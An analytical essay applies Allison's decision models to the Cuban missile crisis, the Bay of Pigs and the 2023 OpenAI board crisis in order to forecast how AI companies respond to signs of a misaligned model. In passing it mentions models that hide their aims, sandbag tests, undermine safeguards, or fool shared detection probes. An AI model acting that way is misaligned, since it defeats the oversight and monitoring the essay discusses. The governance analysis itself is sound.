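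Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, a Stanford doctoral dissertation, checked the story against declassified Navy records and the recollections of officers who took part. Allison was right about the position of the line, which consisted of twelve stations 500 nautical miles from Cuba and did not move until 30 October. But Bouchard rejects the idea that the Navy defied the president. The White House Situation Room plotted the ships' positions, and McNamara went to the Navy's command center every evening for a briefing, so neither Kennedy nor McNamara could have wrongly believed that the line had moved. The CIA reported on 25 October that no Soviet ship had entered the zone since the blockade began. Two had reached Cuba since 23 October, but both were already well inside the zone when it was set up.

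Bouchard thinks Kennedy asked for more time before the first boarding and perhaps suggested a closer line as one way to get it. The Navy preferred to stay out of range of Cuban aircraft until it knew how dangerous they were. Kennedy then probably accepted a compromise in which the ships stayed where they were but could no longer go out to board ships beyond the 500-mile arc. Delay was already part of the plan before 23 October. According to the 22 October entry in the Navy Department Library's day-by-day record, *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, the president's proclamation would include a grace period before the Navy enforced it.

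Dan Caldwell's 1978 research note had earlier tried to settle the matter using the positions of eleven ships, but Bouchard found three errors in it. Only five of the ships had stations on the line. Their positions before the morning of 24 October show only that they were still on their way, and later positions are unreliable because ships often left their stations to refuel or follow Soviet vessels.

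Bouchard reconstructed what Kennedy said to McNamara, relying partly on naval officers who had an interest in denying that the Navy had disobeyed. But the stations and the CIA report don't depend on anyone's memory, so the Navy probably did not ignore Kennedy's order. The episode still gives Model II some support, because the Navy kept the line where it had first planned it, apparently by giving the president a reason he accepted.

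### What leaders can change, and at what price

The military already had plans for air strikes on Cuba, an invasion and a total blockade. According to Bouchard, Kennedy carried out none of them as written. The Navy worked out a limited blockade in only a few days, and it hardly changed its usual boarding procedures except to put Russian-speaking officers on the ships. Leaders could therefore get something new from the Navy quickly, as long as sailors already had the skills to do it.

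Kennedy had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how war plans trapped the leaders of Europe in 1914. He approved the preparations for an invasion one at a time, so that starting them would not commit him to finishing. This kept his options open, but it meant that commanders could not send a short order to execute a plan that everyone already had. They had to write detailed instructions for each step, which overloaded the radio and telegraph circuits. The highest-priority messages sometimes took 48 hours. One commander at Key West waited 38 hours for an urgent message to reach his flagship, which was less than 150 miles away.

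Kennedy also overrode a rule that he had approved himself. On 23 October he agreed that if hostile fire brought down a U-2, his advisers would recommend an immediate strike on the missile site most likely to be responsible, and McNamara could order the strike if Kennedy was unavailable. Four days later a Soviet missile shot down a U-2. This clearly met the conditions, but Kennedy held back to give Khrushchev time to answer a letter. Bouchard calls this one of the most important decisions of the crisis. Written if-then rules are common in AI safety too, and forecasters should allow for leaders setting them aside as easily as Kennedy did.

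### Do simple rules make behavior predictable?

Some critics disputed the logic of Model II as well as its history. Hoyt (2000) counts articles by David Welch and by Bendor and Hammond, both from 1992, among the prominent critiques of work in Allison's tradition. Bendor and Hammond object to the step from simple rules to simple behavior, and give an example in which each decision depends only on the one before:

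x(next) = 3.7 × x × (1 − x)

If the first value is 0.4, the next ten are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913, 0.293, 0.766, 0.664, 0.826 and 0.532. They look random, although the rule involves no chance. A small change in the starting point can also change later values a lot. If x starts at 0.41, the tenth value after it is 0.831 instead of 0.532. A forecaster could know the rule exactly, misjudge today's situation slightly, and still be badly wrong ten decisions later.

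No organization follows this equation. It only proves that simple rules don't always produce simple behavior. In Bendor and Hammond's second, more realistic example, an administrator chooses between two methods, becoming more likely to repeat one when it works and less likely when it fails. If the first method works 80% of the time and the second 60%, a rational administrator who knew this would always use the first. Under Bendor and Hammond's formula, the administrator who learns from experience uses the first about two-thirds of the time and never settles on either. An AI company that learns about caution this way might pause after one warning and continue after the next, without any change in its rules.

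It can also be hard to predict which rule people will apply. A judge follows legal rules, but a lawyer who knows them all may not know which precedent the judge will choose. Staff at an AI company might treat a model's strange behavior as a bug, a security incident or a sign of misalignment, and each label leads to a different procedure and team. The forecast for an ambiguous case may depend largely on who sees the evidence first.

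Bendor and Hammond also argue that Model II understates what organizations can do. People can divide a problem and work on the parts at the same time, and specialists make fewer mistakes than amateurs. Professions notice different things, so an idea that is routine for environmental analysts can be new to the engineers who work beside them. Organizations can also make up for unreliable units by duplicating work, as the US Navy did when it had several teams work independently on a key part of the Polaris missile. If each of n teams succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

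If three teams each have a 50% chance of detecting a misaligned model and they fail independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will detect it. If all three use the same probes, a model that fools one will probably fool the others, and the extra teams add almost nothing. Detection also doesn't stop a model unless somebody acts on the finding.

These objections weaken Model II as a general theory, but the rule of continuity still works as a first guess. Allison compared organizations with a perfectly rational actor, and by that standard routines look like a handicap. Herbert Simon, whose work on organizations was one of Allison's main sources, started from individuals who can't think of everything, and routines mostly help such people. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States could have run a blockade if it had needed to invent every procedure on the spot.

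### The routines of AI companies

AI companies are younger than navies and reorganize more often, so their routines are probably weaker. But they also divide work among groups that train models, test them for dangerous abilities, handle security and sell to customers, so the people with the best evidence that a model is misaligned probably don't set its launch date.

Companies often tie their tests to a schedule. Anthropic's first safety framework, published in 2023, called for new tests each time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold. Such a schedule ensures that someone runs the tests. It also determines when people look for problems, and it may be unclear who should handle a worrying sign that appears between tests.

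A launch date also works as a routine. As it approaches, engineers reserve computing power, marketing staff prepare the announcement and customers make plans. Model II therefore implies that the same evidence against an AI model has less effect the later it arrives, because acting on it near the launch means stopping hundreds of people who are already carrying out a program, not just persuading people who are still deciding.

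Safety frameworks resemble the standard scenarios that armed forces train for, though writing down a scenario is much easier than practicing for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 tracked three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. It set danger levels for each and called for matching safeguards. It treated deliberate underperformance on tests and attempts to undermine safeguards as subjects for research, without the same fixed levels. Yet the signs at OpenBrain point to those dangers. A framework based on abilities suits a model that can do something dangerous on request better than one whose danger lies in its aims, which are much harder to measure. OpenAI's newer governance framework does list loss of control as a risk, so this gap may be narrowing.

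### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training more powerful models until it could meet the safety requirements that its 2023 policy set for them. The new policy separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks all developers should take, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports.

Besides the familiar argument against pausing when others don't, Anthropic said that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, because it could be unclear whether a model near a threshold had crossed it. Critics worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that would trigger an alarm. The two concerns are compatible, because an ambiguous threshold gives poor warning but removing it doesn't make the danger easier to detect.

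Model II would have predicted this if applied to Anthropic's conduct rather than its written policy. A forecaster who relied on the policy in January would have expected Anthropic to stop training if its safety measures fell behind. But the company had kept training stronger models since 2023 and, as far as outsiders know, had never stopped a run because of the pledge. Its conduct stayed much the same when the text changed.

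The revision fits badly with the claim that dramatic change needs an undeniable failure, because no known accident at Anthropic forced it. The pledge may never have been a routine, since nobody had carried it out, or the leaders may have weighed the consequences and changed their minds, which is a Model I explanation. An outsider could tell these apart by learning whether the company had ever prepared for a pause, for example by naming who would halt the training runs and deciding what the research staff would do meanwhile. Without that information, the revision supports only the narrower conclusion that a written promise to do something unfamiliar and expensive is weak evidence that a company will do it.

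The new policy gives Anthropic's staff more recurring tasks. Model II implies they will probably publish the risk reports roughly on schedule, since work that people do every few months becomes a habit. The rare decision to stop depends more than before on the judgment of whoever is in charge that day.

### OpenAI after the July break-in

OpenAI's response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face better fits Allison's account of change. Until then, OpenAI had not monitored the model involved. Within about two months, it had made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, paused training, and delayed parts of its work on Astra.

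Allison would advise hedging any forecast of such a large shift of resources in a single year. His exception for crises covers this shift, but a forecaster can use it only after the crisis has begun. In June, a forecaster following the rule that tomorrow will resemble today would have predicted that unmonitored runs would continue. The rule would have been correct until the break-in, but wrong about nearly everything OpenAI did in the following weeks.

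The response also fits the idea that people search for solutions near the symptom. An unmonitored model had caused the trouble, and monitoring was the most expensive part of the remedy. But Model I can also explain this, since it is sensible to fix what just failed. Evidence that OpenAI had neglected an equally serious danger that had not yet caused an accident would favor the first explanation, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether it had.

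OpenAI changed its practices before it revised its written rules, and was still using the existing Preparedness Framework after these changes. For some months, the published document was therefore a poor guide to what staff were doing, this time because they had become more careful than it required. Outsiders who want to know a company's current routines need to learn about them from its staff or from the outside evaluators now placed in some companies.

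### What the hypothetical company has rehearsed

The hypothetical company's staff could carry out part of each of its four options tomorrow morning, but each option also includes steps that probably nobody has practiced.

| Option | What staff know how to do | What probably has no procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, with more monitoring | Extend the monitors they already run and review the alerts | Deciding which result would make them stop |
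| Pause for three months | Halt a training run, as OpenAI did | Investigating a model that may be hiding its aims, and deciding what evidence ends the pause |
| Stop using and developing the model | Withhold a release and go back to an older model | Removing the model from research that has come to depend on it |
| Tell the government and wait | Send an incident report | Finding an official who has the authority to answer, and working while they wait |

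More monitoring is the option closest to what the company already does, and it needs no new skills. It also lets each department continue its own work, since the safety team gets more data, the research staff keep their model and the sales staff keep their schedule. A forecaster using only Model II might give this option about a 75% chance, a pause about 20%, and the other two options 5% between them.

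Model II also implies that a real company would probably pause for about as long as its usual tests take, which is likely to be weeks rather than the round figure of three months in the hypothetical case. If the results were still ambiguous at the end, nobody would have a rule for what to do next, and the pressure to resume work would be strong.

These percentages should change as a forecaster learns how the company has prepared. The most useful facts would be whether one named person can halt the model's use without calling a meeting, whether an older model is ready to take over its work, and whether the staff have practiced the switch. If they had practiced it in the past year, the chance of a pause might rise to one in three.

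## When does bargaining among insiders decide the outcome?

Routines limit what an organization's leaders can do, but someone still has to choose within those limits. Under Model III, several people share that choice, and usually none of them can make it alone. The outcome then depends on their skill and power as well as on the merits of the options.

### Players, stakes and channels

In Washington, the central players in Allison's bargaining model are the president, the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury, the director of the CIA and the heads of the armed forces. Their staffs and the officials below them also take part, as do some members of Congress, journalists and interest groups. A player's job brings advantages and obligations. The secretary of state, for example, has to advise the president and also speak for the State Department. A secretary who gives way to the Pentagon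 to stay close to the president may lose the diplomats' loyalty.

The players' stakes are whatever they could gain or lose from the outcome. These include their idea of the national interest, but also their organization's budget, programs they have backed, their friends' welfare and their own careers. Allison defines power as effective influence on the outcome. It comes partly from bargaining advantages, such as formal authority, expertise and allies, and partly from the skill and will to use them. It also depends on what the other players think of a person's advantages and skill. A player who loses a fight therefore has less power in the next one, so people choose fights they expect to win. An official with doubts may keep quiet simply because they expect to lose.

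An action channel is an organization's regular route for deciding a kind of issue. It determines who takes part, when they join and whose staff carry out the decision. At an AI company, a model's strange behavior might go to the security team as an incident or to the group that approves launches, and the route would affect who argues about it.

The best-known proposition of Model III is that "where you stand depends on where you sit". Allison's example is the dispute over the B-36 bomber after the Second World War. Admiral Radford testified that the plane was a bad gamble with national security, while Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington said it could destroy targets that might otherwise take an army years of fighting. Both positions were expected, given the men's jobs. Allison thought that a person's job predicts their position very reliably on budgets and weapons purchases, but less reliably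 on other issues, because people also bring their own commitments and obligations to a job.

People's positions also depend on their rank. Leaders want to keep their options open until the uncertainty clears, while the officials below them want to give the boss enough confidence to act. Allison says that people who are unsure of their recommendation lose to people who are sure. A safety team with ambiguous evidence, which can honestly say only that a model is probably fine but might be misaligned, may therefore lose to a colleague who is certain about the launch date.

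One group sometimes wins outright. More often the outcome is a resultant, which no participant intended. Voting theory shows how odd a group's choices can be even when every member is consistent. Suppose three leaders of the hypothetical company rank three of its options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader A | Pause | Continue | Tell the government |
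| Leader B | Continue | Tell the government | Pause |
| Leader C | Tell the government | Pause | Continue |

By two votes to one, the group prefers pausing to continuing, continuing to telling the government, and telling the government to pausing. No single rational actor could have these preferences, for the reason given under Model I. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the outcome, and a forecaster who knew all three members' rankings but not that order could not predict the outcome.

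### How the blockade won

In Allison's Model III account, politics had narrowed Kennedy's choices before the crisis began. The Bay of Pigs had left him vulnerable on Cuba, and Republicans campaigning for the 1962 elections were calling for a blockade or an invasion. Kennedy answered with the public denial and warning in September. Most of his critics wanted an election issue, but their pressure led him to a public commitment that made it very hard to ignore the missiles.

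The same politics discouraged warnings. The CIA's director, John McCone, told Kennedy privately on 22 August that he suspected the Soviets of preparing to send offensive missiles. Kennedy took this as the opinion of a hawk. McCone then sent his deputy four telegrams from his honeymoon on the Riviera, repeating his suspicion. The deputy knew how Kennedy had reacted and was reluctant to send them outside the agency. The intelligence system was slow partly because of its routines and partly because officials did not want to contradict the president without proof.

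When proof of the Soviet missiles in Cuba arrived, Kennedy's advisers disagreed about what the problem was. Robert McNamara argued that the missiles hardly changed the nuclear balance, since it made little difference whether a missile came from Cuba or the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a chance to remove Castro. Robert Kennedy worried that his brother would order a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. The president felt that Khrushchev had lied to him personally and wanted an air strike.

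Allison attributes the change to several factors that coincided. McNamara saw that the president needed a strong response and adopted the blockade as a fallback. He had the best reputation in the cabinet, and his department would carry out whatever Kennedy decided. Robert Kennedy condemned a strike on moral grounds, which made it hard for his brother to order one. Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel and speechwriter, joined them. By the evening of Wednesday 17 October, when Kennedy returned from a campaign trip, the advisers he trusted most agreed. The strike's supporters included McCone, the Joint Chiefs and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. Allison thinks that who they were mattered more to Kennedy than what they argued.

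The coalition's best argument was the Air Force's mistaken estimate that a small strike could not reliably destroy the missiles. Sorensen gave Kennedy a four-page memo making this argument at the airport. No one probed the estimate that week, and Allison left open why. A possible explanation under Model III is that the estimate suited both sides. The blockade's supporters had no reason to prove that a small strike would work, and the Air Force wanted a large one. A forecaster would have similar reason to be wary if everyone at an AI company accepted, without checking, that returning to an older model would take six months.

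Kennedy tentatively chose the blockade on Thursday evening. Supporters of an air strike reopened the argument on Friday, until Robert Kennedy said flatly that the president could not order one. Acheson, who had favored a strike, went home to his farm. On Saturday Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested giving up the American base at Guantánamo, or trading the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy for those in Cuba. Kennedy rejected both ideas, and several advisers attacked Stevenson sharply. Allison speculates that Kennedy had invited Stevenson to make the blockade look like the moderate choice.

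If the missiles had appeared in April 1961, Allison argues, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen would not have taken part in the deliberations, the military would have had more influence, and the United States would probably have bombed Cuba. Nobody can test that claim, but it illustrates Model III's prediction that changing a few members of a group can change its decision even when the evidence stays the same.

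### What the tapes changed

Allison had to rely largely on memoirs, journalism and the recollections of people close to Kennedy. But Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings, and Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published transcripts in *The Kennedy Tapes* (1997). On the first day, Robert Kennedy talked about invading Cuba and wondered whether the United States could stage an incident to justify it. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, concluded from the recordings that Robert was much more hawkish than his memoir suggests. The coalition formed less neatly than in Allison's account, and the moral objection to a strike was not there from the start.

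The recordings also changed the story of how the crisis ended. On 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded that the Americans remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy said repeatedly that most people would think this a fair trade. Most of the advisers who spoke opposed it because they feared the allies would feel betrayed. That evening Kennedy met a smaller group, which agreed to secretly promise to remove the missiles. Robert Kennedy then gave the Soviet ambassador that promise, and the rest of the ExComm did not learn of it. The missiles left Turkey in April 1963. Sorensen, who had edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, admitted in 1989 that he had cut the explicit deal from it.

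Kennedy ended the crisis with a version of the trade for which his advisers had attacked Stevenson a week earlier, against most of the advice in the room. This is hard to describe as a resultant of bargaining among near-equals. Still, he had to hide the trade from his allies, Congress and some of his own officials, which suggests that overruling them openly would have hurt him badly. His most useful power may have been deciding who was in the room.

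### Does the person at the top bargain at all?

Stephen Krasner made a similar point long before the tapes came out, in *Are Bureaucracies Important? (Or Allison Wonderland)* (1972). The president chooses most of the important players, decides which of them get a hearing, and can overrule or replace them. Officials who owe their jobs to the president tend to share the president's values, so what looks like their influence may be the president's own preference. Krasner also thought Model III was dangerous in a democracy, since leaders can use it to blame the bureaucracy for their own choices. If he is right, a forecaster should study the leader's values and mostly ignore disputes among subordinates.

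Robert Art's 1973 critique of the bureaucratic politics approach emphasized what the players share. Officials of the same generation have drawn the same lessons from the same events, and they all answer to the same domestic politics. American leaders after 1945 mostly believed they had to contain communism, whichever department they worked for. An analyst who looks only at disagreements will miss the assumptions that ruled out options before anyone argued. Similarly, nearly all the executives of an AI company may believe that someone will soon build superhuman AI and that it should be them. That belief would affect the decision about a suspect model more than any rivalry between departments.

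Bendor and Hammond object that Model III describes bargaining where there is really a hierarchy, in which the president can give orders. Allison did call the president a "superpower" among lesser powers, and he criticized another scholar for making the participants too equal. But he never worked out when a superior needs to bargain and when an order is enough. Bendor and Hammond also find the model's assumptions unclear. Some passages describe players who calculate cleverly about influence, while others describe people who misunderstand one another and miss deadlines, which makes them much harder to predict.

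Their most useful objection is that people can disagree without having different goals. The earlier figures for the hypothetical company illustrate this, assuming a 50% chance that the rival launches if the company pauses. Two executives both count the harm to others, but one puts the probability of misalignment at 10% and the other at 2%. The first favors a pause, because continuing is worth −10 and pausing is worth 20. The second favors continuing, because it is worth 78 and pausing is worth 60. They may argue as fiercely as people with opposite aims. But if they pool their evidence and agree on 6%, both will favor a pause, which is then worth 40, compared with 34 for continuing.

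Now suppose that both think the probability is 5%, but one counts only the company's losses while the other counts everyone's. Leaving the rival aside, the first values continuing at 90 and the second values it at 45, while both value a pause at 70. More evidence about the model will not make them agree unless it changes the probability a lot. A forecaster who sees a heated argument needs to know whether it is about facts, which better tests can settle, or about values, in which case one side has to win.

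Edward Rhodes tested the claim about seats in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (1994), using the US Navy's budgets. Navy officers belong to rival communities, chiefly aviators, submariners and surface ship officers, and each community wants money for its own equipment. The chief of naval operations comes from one of them. If stands depend on seats and bargaining decides outcomes, spending should shift toward carriers and aircraft under an aviator and toward submarines under a submariner. Rhodes compared the Navy's spending and forces under successive chiefs and found that a chief's community did little to explain them, while shared ideas about the Navy's purpose explained them better.

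This is a serious result because budgets are where Allison expected seats to predict best. The chiefs may still have had favorites. An aviator may have fought for carriers and met resistance from the submariners, the secretary of defense and Congress. Ships also take years to order and build, so one chief can change little in a term of a few years. But the test undermines predicting an organization's decision from its leader's background, as a forecaster might otherwise do for an AI company whose chief executive used to be a safety researcher.

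### Five days at OpenAI

The best-documented power struggle at an AI company took place at OpenAI in November 2023, when a nonprofit board controlled the company. The board's members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat. Most of the participants later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict did not settle whose account of the 2023 events was right.

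In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (October 2025), Sutskever says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He was waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman, and several directors then left for unrelated reasons. At the request of the three outside directors, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to them, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he saw it. He used a disappearing email because he worried the memo would leak. Many of its screenshots and stories came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he did not check the stories with the other people involved.

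Some of the complaints concerned safety. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that he had also told the directors that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved one. Sutskever raised the safety board in his memo too, but he conceded under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through it. According to CBS News, Toner testified that the cause was "a pattern of behavior" that included resistance to the directors' oversight, rather than any single event.

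On Thursday 16 November Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told him on Friday and announced, without giving details, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company the same day.

Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would collapse unless Altman came back, and that its collapse would betray its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever also testified that the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger, while the other directors were more open to it. The idea lasted only briefly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

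On Sunday 19 November the directors announced that they stood by their decision. They replaced Murati, who was by then working to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes court exhibits that include 78 texts between Murati and Altman from that night. D'Angelo was looking for a compromise, which Altman said he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had rejected. Around 2:30 on Monday morning Murati told Altman that things looked "very bad". She also thought a letter from the staff would not matter, because the directors did not care if everyone quit.

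She was wrong about the letter. On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, and OpenAI's staff threatened in the letter to join them unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who also signed, later testified that he wanted to save the company from destruction. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg interview with Murati.

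The two sides kept negotiating on Tuesday, the fifth day of the crisis, and reached a deal late that evening. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, joined him.

### Why the board lost

OpenAI's rules gave the four directors the authority to do what they did. Krasner's argument would therefore favor them, since they stood at the top of the hierarchy and could dismiss anyone. But OpenAI's staff could leave together and continue their work elsewhere, whereas a cabinet that resigns cannot take the army to another government. The researchers could bring Microsoft most of what made the company valuable, and Microsoft had the computing power and had already licensed OpenAI's technology.

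According to California Insider, Nadella testified that he made the offer to prevent the company's collapse, which would also have endangered Microsoft's investment. The offer made the staff's threat credible, because employees who might not have quit without another job could now leave and do the same work with the same colleagues. Many also owned shares, and a planned sale at a valuation of about $86 billion would have let them sell some. Once most colleagues had signed, staying at an empty company looked like the worst choice, so each signature made the next one easier. Social pressure to conform may also have contributed, so the 700 names are weak evidence that 700 people thought the directors were wrong.

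The directors also used their own advantages badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, although McCauley had been a director since 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The directors had a new chief executive, Murati, but no commitment from her to defend their decision. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had said she didn't want the job unless the board could make its decision look legitimate, so each side was waiting for the other to do that. Because the directors never gave the staff a detailed reason for the decision, they could not win over anyone who might have agreed with them.

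Simple versions of Model III don't easily explain how some of the players behaved. Sutskever changed his position between Friday and Monday while holding the same seat. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that Sutskever held $4 billion in vested shares. That looks like an obvious stake, but he testified that he was not worried about losing them. He had also expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, so his change of mind fits Model I just as well, because he learned that the consequences of removing Altman were much worse than he had thought.

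Model I also explains Microsoft's conduct without reference to its internal politics, since a company with billions at risk will try to protect them. It explains OpenAI as a whole less well, because the company dismissed and rehired the same person within five days while its official goal stayed the same. Model II explains why the directors were isolated. They had no staff of their own to investigate complaints and apparently no practiced procedure for replacing a chief executive, while Altman's executives knew how to reach employees, investors and journalists within hours.

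The case is strong evidence that a board with formal authority can lose, but weaker evidence about how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous AI system. The new directors commissioned an investigation from the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI's 2024 summary of it attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. A board that could show staff clear evidence of a misaligned model would have a stronger argument, and some who signed the letter might side with the board.

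### Who holds the votes

Companies that build advanced AI differ in who makes the final decision. At Meta, the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes through shares with ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the votes in its parent company. Directors at such a company can advise a founder but cannot remove one who refuses to go. This resembles Krasner's picture of the president, so a forecaster should mostly study what the founder believes and whom the founder trusts. The founder's equivalent of Robert Kennedy might be a co-founder or an old friend with no formal role in safety. Staff can still leave, which limits the founder, but they cannot appeal to a board with the power to remove the founder.

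OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It kept this power when OpenAI reorganized as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, although Microsoft came out with a slightly larger stake, about 27% to the nonprofit's 26%. Fortune (2025) reported that investors told Altman they did not want the nonprofit's board to be able to endanger their money again, as it had by dismissing him in 2023. Directors who know this will probably try to persuade a chief executive before they try to dismiss one.

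Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect a majority of the company's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. But according to Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust, a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Shareholders would have most reason to do so in a dispute over a profitable but suspect model, which is also when the trustees' independence would matter most.

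A board is in a stronger position when it only has to withhold approval, as with a launch, than when it has to dismiss a chief executive and find a replacement whom the staff will follow. If it refuses a launch, the executives must either obey or openly defy it. But the board can refuse only if the question reaches it. Murati's testimony about the safety board suggests that it might not, because an executive could persuade colleagues that a review is unnecessary. For the hypothetical company, a rule that sends every suspected case of misalignment to the directors might matter more than their power to dismiss anyone.

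### The hypothetical company's players

Suppose that the hypothetical company has an independent board and a chief executive without voting control. Seats alone suggest the following positions.

| Player | What they stand to lose | Source of power | Likely first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The lead, and investors' confidence | Sets the agenda, and the staff's loyalty | Continue, with more monitoring |
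| Head of research | The company's best research tool | Staff who would follow them to a rival | Continue |
| Head of safety | Blame for a missed danger | Expertise, and the threat of a public resignation | Pause |
| Independent directors | Their reputation, and the company's mission | Formal authority | Pause, if someone they trust asks for it |
| Main investor | Its money | Cash and computing power | Continue |

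More monitoring lets all of these people carry on with their own work, so it is the likely outcome even if no one thinks it is the best choice. Under Model III, the government is also more likely to become involved, because people who lose an argument inside can take it outside. In 1962, officials who disagreed with Kennedy's public line on Cuba passed information to Senator Kenneth Keating, one of his critics. A forecaster who knew only what jobs these people held might give more monitoring 65%, a pause 20%, telling the government 12% and stopping 3%. About half of the 12% would be the chance that a dissenter forces the leaders to tell the government.

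Facts about the individuals should change these estimates a lot. The most useful fact is probably the head of research's private opinion of the evidence. Someone who has argued for the model for a year has a lot to lose by changing sides, so their support for a pause would persuade colleagues who discount the safety team. It would also remove the threat that the researchers will leave. If the heads of research and safety both supported a pause, the chance of one might rise to one half.

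It would also help to know whether the directors hear from the safety team directly or only through the chief executive, and whether any director has lined up an interim chief who would publicly defend a pause. The forecaster should ask who supplies the computing power and what the contract lets the supplier do if the company stops work. Upcoming dates matter too, because a share sale planned for next month gives hundreds of employees a personal reason to want good news.

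Outsiders could look up the voting rights and perhaps the date of a share sale, but they could rarely find out what the head of research thinks. In 2023 even Sutskever, who had worked with OpenAI's staff for years, misjudged how they would react to Altman's dismissal.

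## What is groupthink, and how good is the evidence for it?

Under Model III, people who disagree either fight for their view or keep quiet because they expect to lose. Irving Janis studied groups whose members keep quiet because they value the group's harmony, and may eventually stop noticing their doubts. His first case was the Bay of Pigs invasion, which President Kennedy launched less than three months after taking office. Many of the advisers who went along with it served on the ExComm eighteen months later.

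### The Bay of Pigs

Kennedy inherited the plan from President Eisenhower, who had authorized the CIA to help Cuban exiles overthrow Fidel Castro. The agency was training about 1,000 of them in Guatemala. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a guide to the official records, Eisenhower urged Kennedy to speed the project up. The exiles would land near the port of Trinidad, on Cuba's south coast, and hold a beachhead while Cubans rose against Castro. If that failed, they could retreat to the nearby Escambray mountains and join the guerrillas there.

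The Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated the plan in early February 1961. Cuba had an army of 32,000, including police, and a militia of at least 200,000. The chiefs thought the landing could succeed, but that the operation would ultimately need a sizeable uprising or more troops. The exiles had no training in landing from the sea, and their supplies would run short against determined resistance. The chiefs knew the exile force only from second- and third-hand reports. They also warned that the air strikes could fail if the Cubans had jets, though their list of Castro's aircraft contained none. Still, they gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but a reader could easily take it as encouragement.

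Several people had doubts. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, told Kennedy in February, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*, that the world would blame the United States however well it disguised the operation. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wanted to wait and win support from other governments in the Americas. Kennedy wanted to remove Castro without an open American war, and on 11 March he rejected the Trinidad plan as too conspicuous.

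Four days later the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs, a thinly populated swamp about 100 miles to the west. It had an airstrip, so the exiles' bombers could appear to come from inside Cuba. The Joint Chiefs called the site feasible but preferred Trinidad, and they pointed out that few Cubans could reach the swamp to help. The swamp was also too far from the mountains. On 29 March Kennedy asked whether the men could still become guerrillas if the landing failed. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, answered that the whole force would have to withdraw. Yet the inquiry Kennedy ordered afterwards, led by General Maxwell Taylor, found that Kennedy and his senior officials had approved the plan largely because they believed the men could fall back on guerrilla warfare.

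After learning the details, Rusk's deputy, Bowles (1961), told him on 31 March in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)* that he found the proposal "profoundly disturbing". At a White House meeting on 4 April, Senator William Fulbright, whom Kennedy had invited, spoke against the invasion, but the president's other advisers there supported it. A confident telegram on 13 April from the Marine colonel advising the exiles removed most of Kennedy's remaining doubts.

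On 15 April exile bombers with Cuban markings attacked Castro's airfields but destroyed only part of his air force. On Rusk's advice, Kennedy then put off the second strike, which was planned for the morning of the landing. Rusk offered to let Bissell and the CIA's deputy director make their case to the president directly, but they saw no point. The brigade landed on 17 April. Castro's remaining planes sank two of its ships, and his jet trainers were especially deadly to its bombers. By 19 April the exiles were out of ammunition, and Castro's forces captured most of them.

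### Janis's theory

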